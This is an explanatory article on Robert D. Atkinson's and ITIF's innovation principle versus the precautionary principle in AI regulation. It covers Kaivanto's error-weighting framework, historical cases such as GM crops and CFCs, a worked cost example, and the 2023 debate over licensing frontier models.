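# Robert D. Atkinson's innovation principle and the precautionary principle in AI regulation

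## What are the two principles, and who is Robert Atkinson?

The precautionary principle and the innovation principle are rival rules for how governments should treat new technology whose dangers are uncertain. The precautionary principle holds that a possible serious harm justifies restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. Under the innovation principle, as the economist Robert D. Atkinson and his colleagues define it, governments allow and encourage new technology by default and add targeted rules only where other safeguards fall short. The precautionary principle grew out of environmental policy, and the argument over it reached artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s. In 2017 the European Parliament resolved that AI and robotics research and its commercial use should follow the precautionary principle. Atkinson's colleagues Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin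 cited that resolution as a warning in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and urged governments to adopt the innovation principle instead.

### Atkinson and his institute

According to the profile *Robert D. Atkinson* from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Atkinson earned a doctorate in city and regional planning at the University of North Carolina, then directed projects at the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress on technology. He later ran an economic policy council in Rhode Island and became vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats. In 2006 he founded ITIF, a Washington think tank for science and technology policy, and was its president for the next twenty years. Every administration from Clinton's to Biden's appointed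 him to an advisory body. The first Trump administration chose him for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum. Castro, who had joined ITIF in 2007 and directed its Center for Data Innovation, succeeded him at ITIF on 4 May 2026, and Atkinson stayed on as a senior fellow.

ITIF takes money from companies with a direct stake in AI rules. Its *Our Supporters* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the supporters that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year.

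Atkinson calls his school of thought innovation economics, the view that growth comes mainly from new technology. ITIF's page *Economic Theory* presents it as a sounder guide than neoclassical or neo-Keynesian economics, the two traditions that dominate economic policy. In *Innovation Economics*, Atkinson and Ezell (2012) blamed a weak US innovation economy for part of the Great Recession and for the slow recovery, and warned of lower living standards if Washington did not change its policies. According to this school, a rule that delays a useful technology makes the whole country poorer than it would otherwise have been. The loss is easy to overlook because people don't miss a product that never reached the market.

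Atkinson attacks regulation, but the same premise also leads him to ask a good deal of government. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) named him as one of three thinkers trying to explain the state's role in the economy, and noted that much of his work consisted of urging federal spending on science. In 2026 he was still calling for industrial policy to rebuild American manufacturing. ITIF's published principles similarly hold that innovation is "almost always a force for good", that companies should compete under relatively few restrictions, and that the state should support research and skills through "limited, but smart" action. ITIF's analysts reject both romantic views of free markets and anti-corporate populism.

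### The precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle and traces the idea to West Germany in the 1970s, where planners faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea. In 1987 the ministers responsible for the North Sea accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before science had clearly established a causal link. Later versions differ in how much they require and of whom.

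The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. They agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. The principle covers only grave threats, applies to states according to their capabilities, and allows regulators to compare what a measure costs with what it protects. It does not assign the burden of proof. A government that follows it can still decide not to act for reasons other than scientific uncertainty.

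The strong form dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Their Wingspread Statement applies to any activity that raises threats to health or the environment, whether or not the damage would be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. It also settles a question that Rio left open by stating that the proponent of the activity "should bear the burden of proof". Kaivanto adds a still stricter version from 2002, under which an activity stays prohibited until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, this version requires complete certainty, which is a higher standard than American criminal courts require for a conviction, and it is hard to think of a technology that could have met it.

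An example shows how the versions differ in practice. In *The PP and innovation*, the OECD imagines a regulator who has to decide whether to approve the first steam engine while already knowing modern climate science. If the only choices were yes or no, the regulator might well refuse, and would forgo industrialisation and the higher living standards it brought. But the regulator could also allow the engine on condition of periodic reviews, or begin with small pilots and tighten the rules as evidence came in. The OECD favours this second approach, which uses precaution to manage how a technology enters society. The Wingspread wording makes that approach harder, because the engine's builder would first have to carry the burden of proof.

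Atkinson defines the precautionary principle strictly. In *The EU's innovation policy only fools itself*, he wrote that the European Union remained committed to a principle under which those who propose a possibly harmful action "must bear the burden of proving it will not" do harm. Castro and McLaughlin use nearly the same words and add that, under the principle, governments should limit the technology until that proof exists. These definitions are at least as strict as Wingspread, and the European institutions do not obviously hold to them. In 2016 the European Political Strategy Centre, then the European Commission's in-house think tank, described precaution as including examining the benefits and costs of both acting and doing nothing, in a passage that the OECD quotes. An argument against the Wingspread version may therefore not apply to the Rio version. Atkinson could reply that regulators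 demand proof of safety in practice, whatever their doctrine, but a definition cannot establish how regulators behave.

### ITIF's innovation principle

Castro and McLaughlin, rather than Atkinson, give the fullest statement of the innovation principle. They begin by generalising that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and that the risks are "modest and not irreversible". A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it or compensate for it once they notice it. If most harms are reversible, society can let a technology go ahead, watch what happens, and repair the damage.

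They therefore propose that, before writing a new rule, a regulator should consider whether market forces, existing laws or tort law (under which injured people can sue for damages) will manage the risk. New regulation is justified where it is reasonable to expect that these will not suffice and where the potential harm is more than minor. The regulator should then design and enforce the rule to achieve its goal with the least possible damage to innovation. Finally, the law should concentrate on punishing those who cause harm, and be slow to restrict beneficial or benign uses.

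An earlier proposal by Castro and Alan McQuinn shows how the last step could work. As ITIF's *New Report Shows How to Tell Mountains from Mole Hills* (2015) summarises it, a company's penalty would depend on its intent and the harm to consumers. A company that made an honest mistake and hurt nobody would have to resolve the complaint but pay no penalty. The worry is that firms will stop experimenting if they expect punishment for every error.

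The innovation principle permits regulation, a point people often overlook when they argue about it. Castro and McLaughlin write that it is not an argument for "a ban on regulation of new technologies", and they distinguish it from an almost completely hands-off approach. In their conclusion, they reject "libertarianism". They call it completely legitimate, for example, for governments to regulate self-driving cars for safety, but object when governments hold the cars back to protect drivers' jobs.

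The other is an exception for some technologies, such as nuclear power. In a single sentence, Castro and McLaughlin accept the precautionary principle for these "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". Once they grant that the worst possible outcome can decide which principle applies, the innovation principle becomes a default with exceptions, and a dispute about any given technology becomes a dispute about whether it is one of them. They offer no test for deciding this beyond the word "catastrophic". They treat AI as an ordinary technology, but they need a separate argument for that. The general claim that most innovations are harmless isn't enough, because it was also true in 1950, when nuclear reactors were an exception.

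Kaivanto reads the ITIF text less charitably. He sorts versions of both principles by how they treat two errors: mistaken refusals, which block or delay a beneficial technology, and mistaken approvals, which let through one that does serious harm. Weak versions of either principle require a regulator to weigh the consequences of both errors, so a government can adopt both principles. In the strongest versions, avoiding one of the errors takes priority over everything else, and no trade-off is possible. Kaivanto puts ITIF's principle among the strongest versions, as a mirror image of the strictest form of precaution, and notes that Castro and McLaughlin never give it a concise formal definition.

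The remark about definition is fair. "Modest", "more than minor" and "reasonable expectation" all lack thresholds, so two officials could apply the procedure in good faith and reach opposite results. The classification seems too harsh. It fits the report's rhetoric, in which Castro and McLaughlin contrast a "hope-based" principle with a "fear-based" one and tell policymakers to reject precaution thoroughly. But the procedure lets a regulator act on potential harms, and the nuclear exception would make no sense if the benefits of innovation outranked every risk. Because the report's rule is more moderate than its rhetoric, critics and admirers can both find passages that support their views.

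Atkinson himself was using the term by January 2016, three years before the report, in the same essay on European innovation policy. He warned there that European firms often emerge from regulation to find that rivals in countries "committed to an alternative 'innovation principle'" have an unassailable lead. He did not define the phrase, but he wrote of "replacing the precautionary principle with the innovation principle" and proposed a first step, an Office of Innovation Review inside the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board. Its staff would press the Commission's departments to promote innovation, or at least to regulate in the way least damaging to it. In ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to the "Techlash"* (2019), Atkinson and his colleagues again criticised Europe for regulating potential harms. They argued for "tech realism", the view that technology drives progress and also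 poses real problems that deserve considered responses. Atkinson takes the same attitude in both works, but Castro and McLaughlin wrote his institute's detailed definition of the innovation principle.

### Two neighbouring ideas

The idea closest to the innovation principle is permissionless innovation, a phrase that Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, made popular in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. The book was published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In its preface, Thierer reduces technology policy to a "permission question", which is whether the makers of a new technology must seek officials' approval before they develop and deploy it. He argues that experiments should generally go ahead by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm to society. Castro and McLaughlin cite the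 book several times. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) quotes their definition of the innovation principle and calls permissionless innovation "another name for the same idea".

The two are not quite the same. Thierer is concerned with prior approval, and a government could satisfy him by leaving the courts, consumer protection law and product recalls to deal with harm afterwards. ITIF's principle also calls for government to actively encourage the technology. Castro and McLaughlin want public pilot programmes and help for workers who lose their jobs to automation, as one would expect from an institute Atkinson founded. On paper, they also set a lower bar for regulation than Thierer, because they require only that harm be more than minor, while he requires it to be serious.

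Thierer has the more permissive slogan, but he is more cautious than Castro and McLaughlin about at least one form of AI, autonomous weapons. He would reserve the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life, and he thinks autonomous weapons already meet that test. Castro and McLaughlin consider a ban on such weapons an unwise precautionary policy because they think it would slow AI research with civilian uses.

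The European innovation principle shares a name with ITIF's but works quite differently. The European Risk Forum, an industry group, proposed it in 2013 in an open letter to the presidents of the three main EU institutions. In a passage the OECD reproduces, the group wrote that whenever officials consider a policy or regulation, they should see that its impact on innovation is "assessed and addressed". Encompass, in *The Innovation Principle*, lists two other business associations, BusinessEurope and the European Round Table, among the campaign's backers. It also records an early success in June 2015, when Carlos Moedas, then the EU's research commissioner, asked how to base regulation on an innovation principle "as well as a precautionary principle".

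The European principle is thus procedural. Officials must find out how a rule will affect innovation, but they remain free to adopt it. The principle has no basis in the EU treaties or in legislation, and the Commission treats it as a tool for designing better law. Some scholars suspect that lobbyists promoted it to neutralise the precautionary principle. Kaivanto finds that the wording can be read in two ways: "assessed" means officials need only account honestly for the effects on innovation, while "addressed" could mean they must prevent every negative effect, which would bring the principle close to the position he attributes to ITIF.

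Atkinson may have picked up the phrase from this campaign, since he first used it in print for a Brussels audience, soon after Moedas's speech. The office he proposed would have done roughly what the European principle requires, but he wanted the innovation principle to replace the precautionary one, whereas Moedas wanted both. According to Kaivanto, the European version guided the drafting of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 throughout. A lawmaker who supports an innovation principle for AI has therefore not necessarily accepted Atkinson's.

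## Why does Atkinson put AI under the innovation principle, and does the argument hold?

Castro and McLaughlin treat AI as an ordinary technology, but most of the case for doing so comes from Atkinson. Atkinson (2016), in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, tried to debunk five fears about AI and told policymakers to operate on "the innovation principle, not the precautionary principle". Three years later Atkinson (2019), in *Don’t Fear AI*, returned to the subject for the European Investment Bank, this time writing mostly about growth and jobs. He does not set the argument out formally in either work. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

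1. Slower AI is costly, because it means lower incomes and slower progress in health care, the environment and much else.
2. AI systems are tools in human hands, "no different than shovels or tractors".
3. AI with human-level general intelligence is not near, and may never arrive.
4. Governments can therefore correct AI's harms as they appear, without slowing the technology beforehand.
5. So precaution towards AI costs more than it saves.

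### What slower AI would cost

Atkinson has good grounds for saying that delay is expensive. In the 2019 essay he noted that labour productivity in the European Union had grown by only 0.7 per cent a year since the financial crisis. At that rate, incomes take a century to double. He thought a new wave of six technologies, with AI perhaps the most important, could raise growth to about 3 per cent and cut the doubling time to 27 years, though steady growth of 3 per cent would take only about 23. At his growth rates, postponing the whole wave by two years would leave output per worker a little over 4 per cent lower than it would be without the delay. That would be a serious loss, but people could live through it and partly make it up.

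In 2016 Atkinson called the cost of slower AI "enormous", but he also predicted that AI would raise productivity growth only modestly, as past technologies had, and would not change the overall number of jobs. Both claims can be true over several decades, because modest gains compound. The loss from a delay of a year or two, however, would be modest. Anyone who thinks even a short delay would be a disaster has to believe that AI is much more powerful than Atkinson thought, which makes it harder to compare AI to a shovel.

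Most of Atkinson's 2019 essay is about the fear of job losses. He answered it with the standard economic argument that firms automate to cut costs, competition forces them to lower their prices, and customers spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. He accepted that some workers would suffer in the process and that the losses would fall mainly on low-wage occupations, and he wanted governments to help those workers change jobs. The innovation principle is best suited to this kind of harm, since officials can see it happening and compensate the people it hurts.

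### Tools, and the distance to human-level AI

The comparison with shovels and tractors is mainly a claim about responsibility. If AI is a tool, the people who use it answer for what it does, and existing law already covers most of the ways they might misuse it. Atkinson applied this reasoning to privacy, arguing that data-handling rules apply whether or not an agency uses machine learning. On bias, he said that an organisation that wants to discriminate doesn't need AI to do it, and he thought the systems were less biased than people in most cases. Seven years later, Atkinson (2023) told a US Senate forum that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, "are just software".

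Even if all of this is right, AI could still be dangerous. A nuclear reactor is also a tool, and Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power. Knowing that something is a tool helps a court decide whom to blame, but it doesn't help a regulator judge how much damage the tool could do.

Atkinson's argument therefore depends on human-level AI being far off. In *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he told a California oversight commission that artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at any kind of problem, was about as likely to emerge in the next century as an asteroid was to destroy the Earth. He gave no figure for either event. One of his reasons, given in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and the Future of Work* (2017), was that alarming forecasts relied on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles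 about every two years, and that this doubling was already slowing.

His other reason was that new technology always spreads slowly. In the 2019 essay, Atkinson argued that this happens because early versions are crude, firms keep old equipment until it wears out, and most organisations wait for others to go first. His best example is the push-button lift, which dates from 1923, though it took until 1990 for most lift operators' jobs in the United States to disappear. He has held to this view. In *Busting Tech Myths* (Tews, 2024), an interview with Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, he called the pace of technological change "incredibly slow". In *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble* (Atkinson, 2026), he expected AI to go through a few hiccups before a long period of robust growth.

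The history of the lift is good evidence about adoption, which is what matters for employment, but much weaker evidence about danger. Millions of employers have to install a technology before it changes the labour market, whereas a single laboratory could build a dangerous system, and a single group could misuse one, while most firms were still deciding whether to buy. Adoption could be as slow as forecast even if the best systems improve very fast.

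### Why Atkinson calls extinction a myth

The last of the 2016 report's five myths is that smart machines will take over and perhaps exterminate humanity. Atkinson replied that people would be lucky to get machines "smart enough to make us a sandwich". The op-ed version, HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, named the people he was answering, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that advanced AI might leave a world of technological marvels with nobody alive to enjoy them.

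Atkinson backed the joke with three arguments. He thought that people who feared AI overestimated the pace of progress, since chips were improving more slowly and AI was advancing only modestly outside deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. He also thought that machines and human minds differed so much that even major advances in computing were highly unlikely to produce human imagination or adaptability. Finally, he argued that if people did build human-level machines, they would keep control of them, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe".

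Slow progress outside deep learning does not show that AI is safe, because deep learning alone could create a danger if it keeps improving. The difference between machines and minds does not show this either, because a machine could be dangerous without resembling a human mind if it were good enough at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers.

The argument about control matters most, since it is the only one that would still apply if Atkinson were wrong about timing. He supports it by saying that we sell any technology only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But companies weigh the drawbacks for themselves and their customers, which are often smaller than the drawbacks for everyone else. They can also be honestly mistaken about whether a product is safe. And if people did refuse to build such machines until they knew they were largely safe, they would be following something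 close to the precautionary principle. Atkinson expects builders to do this voluntarily, while his opponents want someone to check that they do.

In his 2018 testimony, Atkinson also attributed the widespread fear of AI to a "panic cycle" in which critics make outsized claims about a new technology, journalists and politicians amplify them, and the fear peaks and then fades as people get used to the product. He said the United States was in the rising phase for AI. The pattern is plausible, and it gives a reason to give less weight to the amount of alarm. But it cannot show that a particular alarm is false, because critics, journalists and politicians would have the same incentives to spread a true warning.

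### The historical cases

Castro and McLaughlin's 2019 report uses historical cases to argue that such alarms are usually false. The most serious case is genetically modified crops, which several countries banned farmers from growing or importers from bringing in, despite what Castro and McLaughlin call a virtually unanimous scientific consensus that the crops are safe. According to research they cite, African countries that delayed approval lost thousands of lives to malnourishment that the crops could have prevented. They add that bans raise food prices and that farmers clear more forest to make up for the lower yields of conventional crops. If those estimates are right, a mistaken refusal can kill people without anyone being able to name the victims. The case counts most heavily against governments that keep refusing after the evidence has come in. It is less useful for deciding what to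 do while scientists still disagree, which is the situation the Rio version of the precautionary principle addresses.

Their second case is the early internet. Castro and McLaughlin credit American success online to the federal government's mostly holding back, and contrast this with heavier regulation in Europe. The comparison is suggestive, but the two economies differed in many other ways, and Castro and McLaughlin say elsewhere in the report that US defence agencies were a significant source of money for the internet. Their European example doesn't fit well either. They say that many jurisdictions restricted the ride-hailing app Uber out of concern for the local taxi industry, but such restrictions protect an existing business rather than guard against danger.

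The third case concerns radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that transmit data by radio. In the early 2000s privacy advocates called for bans on several uses of them, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that the chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". Castro and McLaughlin report that the feared tracking never happened, and that the tags now help shops reduce theft and help border officers scan passports faster. This is a fair example of a worst case that didn't happen. But they don't consider whether the warnings led anyone to design the chips more carefully, so we can't tell from their account whether the harm was prevented or was never going to occur.

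In hindsight, the caution looks mistaken in all three cases and in the report's smaller examples, such as a New Jersey town's 1982 ban on pedestrians wearing a Sony Walkman while crossing the street. Castro and McLaughlin can use these cases to illustrate the downsides of precaution, but not to estimate how often warnings are wrong. For that, they would have to start from a list of warnings and count how many came true.

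Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, would count as a case where the warnings were right. Industry had valued CFCs because they seemed unusually safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, about a decade before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases down. As Kaivanto points out, the phase-out had drawbacks too. Some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. ITIF could fairly add that society noticed the harm from CFCs and acted in time to limit it. But the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, and if the chemical process had been faster or less visible, there might not have been time to limit the harm.

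There is also evidence that a ban need not hold back the science around it. In *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites*, a reply to ITIF, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, notes that biology and chemistry went on flourishing after governments banned biological and chemical weapons.

### Kaivanto's way of weighing the two mistakes

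A regulator can't work out what to do about a new case from a list of past ones. Kaivanto proposes a method that doesn't assume which mistake is worse. He takes it from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about how much evidence should set off an alarm.

Suppose that an innovation is either harmless or harmful, and the regulator doesn't know which. The regulator can therefore err by a mistaken refusal (a type I error) or a mistaken approval (a type II error). (Atkinson used the same terms in 2016, but for the errors that AI systems themselves make or prevent.) The regulator estimates the cost of each mistake, over and above the cost of the correct decision, and the probability that the innovation is harmful. Researchers then supply evidence, which is imperfect but tends to look worse when the innovation really is harmful. The remaining problem is where to set the threshold for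 stepping in. Expected costs are lowest when the regulator sets it at

threshold = (probability of harmless × cost of mistaken refusal) ÷ (probability of harmful × cost of mistaken approval)

and intervenes if the evidence is more than that many times as likely under "harmful" as under "harmless". Say the chance of harm is 10 per cent, a mistaken refusal costs 1 unit and a mistaken approval costs 90. The threshold is then 0.9 ÷ 9, or 0.1, and the regulator should intervene unless the evidence favours "harmless" by more than ten to one.

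The regulator should show a red light at once if the threshold is so low that hardly any evidence could justify permission, and a green light if it is so high that hardly any evidence could justify refusal. Between these extremes is an amber range, where the regulator should wait and monitor because evidence can change the decision. Kaivanto identifies the weak precautionary principle with the red end and the weak innovation principle with the green end. A government can hold both without contradiction, because they apply under different probabilities and different losses from a wrong decision. The strongest versions of the principles don't fit the formula, because ruling out any trade-off amounts to assigning an infinite loss to one of the mistakes.

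If researchers cannot tell harmful innovations from harmless ones at all, the amber range disappears, and a regulator should stop everything with a threshold below 1 and permit everything with a threshold above 1. Kaivanto uses this to explain why people polarise. Those who distrust research on AI risk rely on their own sense of the losses, so some want to remove every restriction and others want to shut AI development down.

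His practical remedy is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product with real users, usually for about six months and sometimes with temporary exemptions from the rules. The small scale limits the damage from a mistaken approval, which keeps the decision in the amber range while the regulator learns. Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox called AI Airlock in 2024 for AI systems used as medical devices.

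Kaivanto doubts that this can work for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build chatbots and other products. A regulator can list the ways a diagnostic tool might fail, but nobody can list everything that careless or malicious users might do with a general-purpose model, and some of these models run on private computers and cross borders easily. Without such a list, the regulator has no cost estimates to put into the formula. He concludes that sandboxes suit particular applications of these models, and that extending them to the models themselves would need a different justification. His method therefore works best for the everyday uses of AI where Atkinson's case is already strong, and helps least with the most general systems, over which Atkinson and his critics disagree most. Kaivanto also admits that interest groups will fight over the numbers even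 where the method applies.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the worst case. Suppose a government can delay an AI technology by two years, and the delay would lose 20 units of benefit but halve the chance of a serious harm.

| Assumption | Expected harm without delay | Harm the delay avoids | Net result of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 500 units, 1% chance | 5 | 2.5 | −17.5 |
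| Harm of 100,000 units, 0.1% chance | 100 | 50 | +30 |
| Harm of 100,000 units, 0.1% chance, delay does not lower the risk | 100 | 0 | −20 |
| Harm of 100,000 units, 0.1% chance, nine-tenths of it repairable | 10 | 5 | −15 |

Delay isn't worthwhile for the moderate harm, because even a delay that removed the danger completely would prevent a loss of only 5 units while causing a loss of 20. Delay is worthwhile for the catastrophic harm, even though that harm is ten times less likely. Atkinson's reasoning fits the first row, and most of the harms he discusses, such as lost jobs and biased decisions, plausibly belong there.

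The third row shows a weakness in his opponents' case. Even if a catastrophe is possible, delay may be useless, because it helps only if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer. In the catastrophic case, the two-year delay must remove at least a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile. It might not do so if building AI is the only way researchers learn how to make it safe, or if a less careful rival moves ahead. Atkinson has this second possibility in mind when he says, in the interview with Tews, that in China "the pedal is to the metal". A government can also fund safety research without delaying anything, as Atkinson recommended in 2016.

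The case for delay also doesn't require treating extinction as infinitely bad. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Howard objects that once people assign infinite negative value to an AI apocalypse, even the slightest chance of it outweighs every benefit. He is right about infinities, and Kaivanto excludes them for a similar reason. The catastrophe in the table is finite, so whether the argument favours delay depends on the catastrophe's probability. If that were below 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500, the delay would no longer be worth 20 units. Taken literally, Atkinson's comparison with the asteroid would put the danger from human-level AI far below that.

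### Irreversible harm

The last row of the table shows why it matters whether harm can be undone. When people can repair nine-tenths of the damage, the same catastrophe at the same probability no longer justifies the delay. For such harms, "fix it when it appears" is a good policy and cheaper than trying to foresee every problem, but it requires that someone notices the harm, can still stop it, and can repair or compensate for the damage already done.

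Economists have a further reason for caution when a harm is irreversible. Kaivanto takes it from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is permanent, whereas a society that waits can still build later if the wilderness turns out to be worth little. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, called option value, and a mistaken approval destroys that value in addition to doing other harm. Christian Gollier and colleagues extended the idea in 2000 and found that, under certain conditions, greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter early limits. ITIF's analysts tend to reason the opposite way, giving a harm less weight because it is speculative. That is reasonable while people can still correct the mistake, but when the harm is irreversible, uncertainty is part of the reason to wait.

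Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Patients can die while a treatment waits for approval, just as they can die from an unsafe drug, and people died of malnourishment in the crop example. Irreversibility therefore favours precaution only when the harm from going ahead could be much larger than the harm from waiting, especially if going ahead could destroy people's ability to correct their mistakes.

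Atkinson's argument thus depends mainly on the premise that governments can correct AI's harms as they appear. Even if he is right that delay is harmful and that AI is a tool, his conclusion follows only if AI's worst harms are either reversible or very unlikely. He relies on the assurance that people would not build dangerous machines to argue that these harms are reversible, and on his forecast that human-level AI is far off to argue that they are unlikely.

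Castro and McLaughlin rely on the same forecast. They dismiss Musk's warnings as "nonsense" and quote an AI executive who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, as someone was to build the space station from Lego by accident. Given their nuclear exception, they would have to accept precaution for AI too if they came to think a mistake with it could be equally catastrophic. The dispute is therefore partly about how likely such a mistake is, whether anyone would notice it in time, and whether delay would make it less likely. Better evidence could in principle settle those questions, but not how much present benefit a society should give up for protection while the evidence is still poor.

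## What does the principle imply for AI laws and a new AI agency?

The innovation principle leaves officials a lot of room for judgement, so its practical meaning depends on which policies its supporters accept. In their 2019 report, Castro and McLaughlin reviewed 11 laws and proposals that they considered precautionary and judged all of them unwise. They sorted the policies by how severely each restricts AI.

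| Treatment of AI | Policies |
|---|---|
| Too dangerous to allow | Bans on autonomous weapons, government use of facial recognition, self-driving cars and delivery robots |
| Too dangerous unless proven safe | A federal algorithm safety board, temporary permits to phase in driverless trucks, special permits for drone flights |
| Too dangerous without strict rules | Consent laws for biometric data, limits on testing and using self-driving cars, duties to explain AI decisions, a right to human review |

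A New York taxi association requested one of the bans in 2017, urging the state to keep self-driving cars off the road for 50 years because drivers would lose their jobs. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law is an example of the strict rules. It requires a business to get written consent before it records a fingerprint or scans a face. A mother sued the amusement park company Six Flags under this law after it scanned her son's thumb for a season pass. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs need not show actual harm, which exposed the company to damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Castro and McLaughlin thought Six Flags should pay little or nothing, since nobody was hurt.

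Only the policies in the middle row clearly match Castro and McLaughlin's own definition of the precautionary principle. The taxi association wanted to protect jobs even if the cars worked well. The Illinois law gives people control over their biometric data whether or not anything goes wrong. Someone who supports precaution towards dangerous technology could reject both policies, so the list makes the precautionary principle look responsible for more bad policy than it is.

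### The algorithm safety board and the alternative to it

The best-known proposal in the middle row is from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who called in 2017 for a National Algorithms Safety Board to audit, monitor and license "major" algorithms. A bank that wanted to change how it assigns credit, for example, would go before the board first. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective.

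Castro and McLaughlin replied that existing agencies could already do the job. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, oversees algorithms in medical devices, including one that checks images of the eye for damage from diabetes. They doubted that anyone could define a "major" algorithm, which Shneiderman acknowledged was difficult. They warned that a board with power over social media feeds would influence what news people see. They also argued that trials before release would be slow and expensive, especially for systems that keep learning and might need new approval after every change. Finally, they feared that a board would lead the public to think all algorithms are risky, when most make minor decisions such as which film to recommend.

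These are good objections to a board that reviews algorithms in general. They are much weaker against a body that examines only a few of the most capable models, because those are easy to distinguish from a film recommender and their developers can afford the tests. The problem of definition remains, and ITIF's analysts were still working on it in 2026.

In place of the 11 policies, Castro and McLaughlin recommend that governments:

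- hold the operator of an AI system, meaning the company or agency that deploys it, accountable for harm, with penalties that rise with its negligence and the damage done;
- encourage pilot programmes, such as a six-month trial of AI border checks in Hungary, Latvia and Greece that could not stop anyone from crossing;
- help workers who lose their jobs to automation to move into new ones;
- judge AI by the standard that applies to people, so that self-driving cars may go on sale once they are safer than human drivers;
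- write rules for particular uses, sector by sector, and avoid a single regulator for all AI.

Under the first recommendation, an operator would have to show that it had controls to check that the system worked as intended, and that it corrected harmful results. Castro and McLaughlin place this duty on operators rather than developers because operators choose how to use an algorithm. This makes sense for a bank that picks a credit-scoring model. It works less well when a general-purpose model does something nobody asked for, because usually only the developer can inspect or retrain the model.

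### The 2023 dispute over licences

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license powerful AI models. Several senators also favoured licences. According to ITIF's *Sudden Push to Require Licenses for Advanced AI Sparks Major Debate* (2023), critics immediately warned that licensing could harm innovation and smaller companies. Castro said a "one-size-fits-all regulator" made no sense because AI in health care differs from AI in transport, and a general regulator would not understand either industry well.

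His colleague Omaar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, developed the argument in a statement on the hearing. She said the United States has separate regulators for consumer finance and health care because harm means something very different in each. She added that Washington never set up a federal internet agency or required every internet company to get a licence. Instead, existing regulators adapted to the new risks. She wanted Congress to give them more technical expertise and to pass a national privacy law.

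Omaar's argument is persuasive for AI products with a particular use. The FDA can judge whether a diagnostic tool misses too many tumours much better than a general AI agency could. But neither the FDA nor a banking regulator has a reason to find out whether the model underneath the tool could also help someone break into a power grid. Each agency sees only the uses in its own industry, and a general-purpose model is on the market before most of those uses exist. If the model's most serious danger is a cyberattack, that danger may not belong to any one industry.

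Sector regulators and a body that tests models can also work side by side. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) for both pre-release tests of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) and support for the agencies that oversee particular uses. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argued that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with frontier models. The comparison with cars is loose, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. But car regulation does show that a government can set binding safety standards without licensing each product.

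The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Sexton also thinks its $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. If Congress made CAISI's approval compulsory without giving it more staff, companies could wait a long time for an answer, the kind of delay that ITIF fears.

### What Atkinson himself has said

Atkinson has said little about licences or a new agency. His statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum in November 2023 was about jobs and skills and mentioned neither. He told the senators to "do everything possible to accelerate" AI development and adoption, criticised calls for a six-month moratorium on AI research, and ended with a brief warning against restrictive rules like those the EU was introducing. He did not discuss whether rules should become stricter as risk rises.

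Atkinson was fairly generous about President Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. In a comment to the *Washington Examiner* that ITIF republished, he called it "great" that the White House had consulted all the agencies, but he would have preferred something that Congress and the White House had agreed on. His objection concerns the procedure and doesn't show what he thought of the reporting rule.

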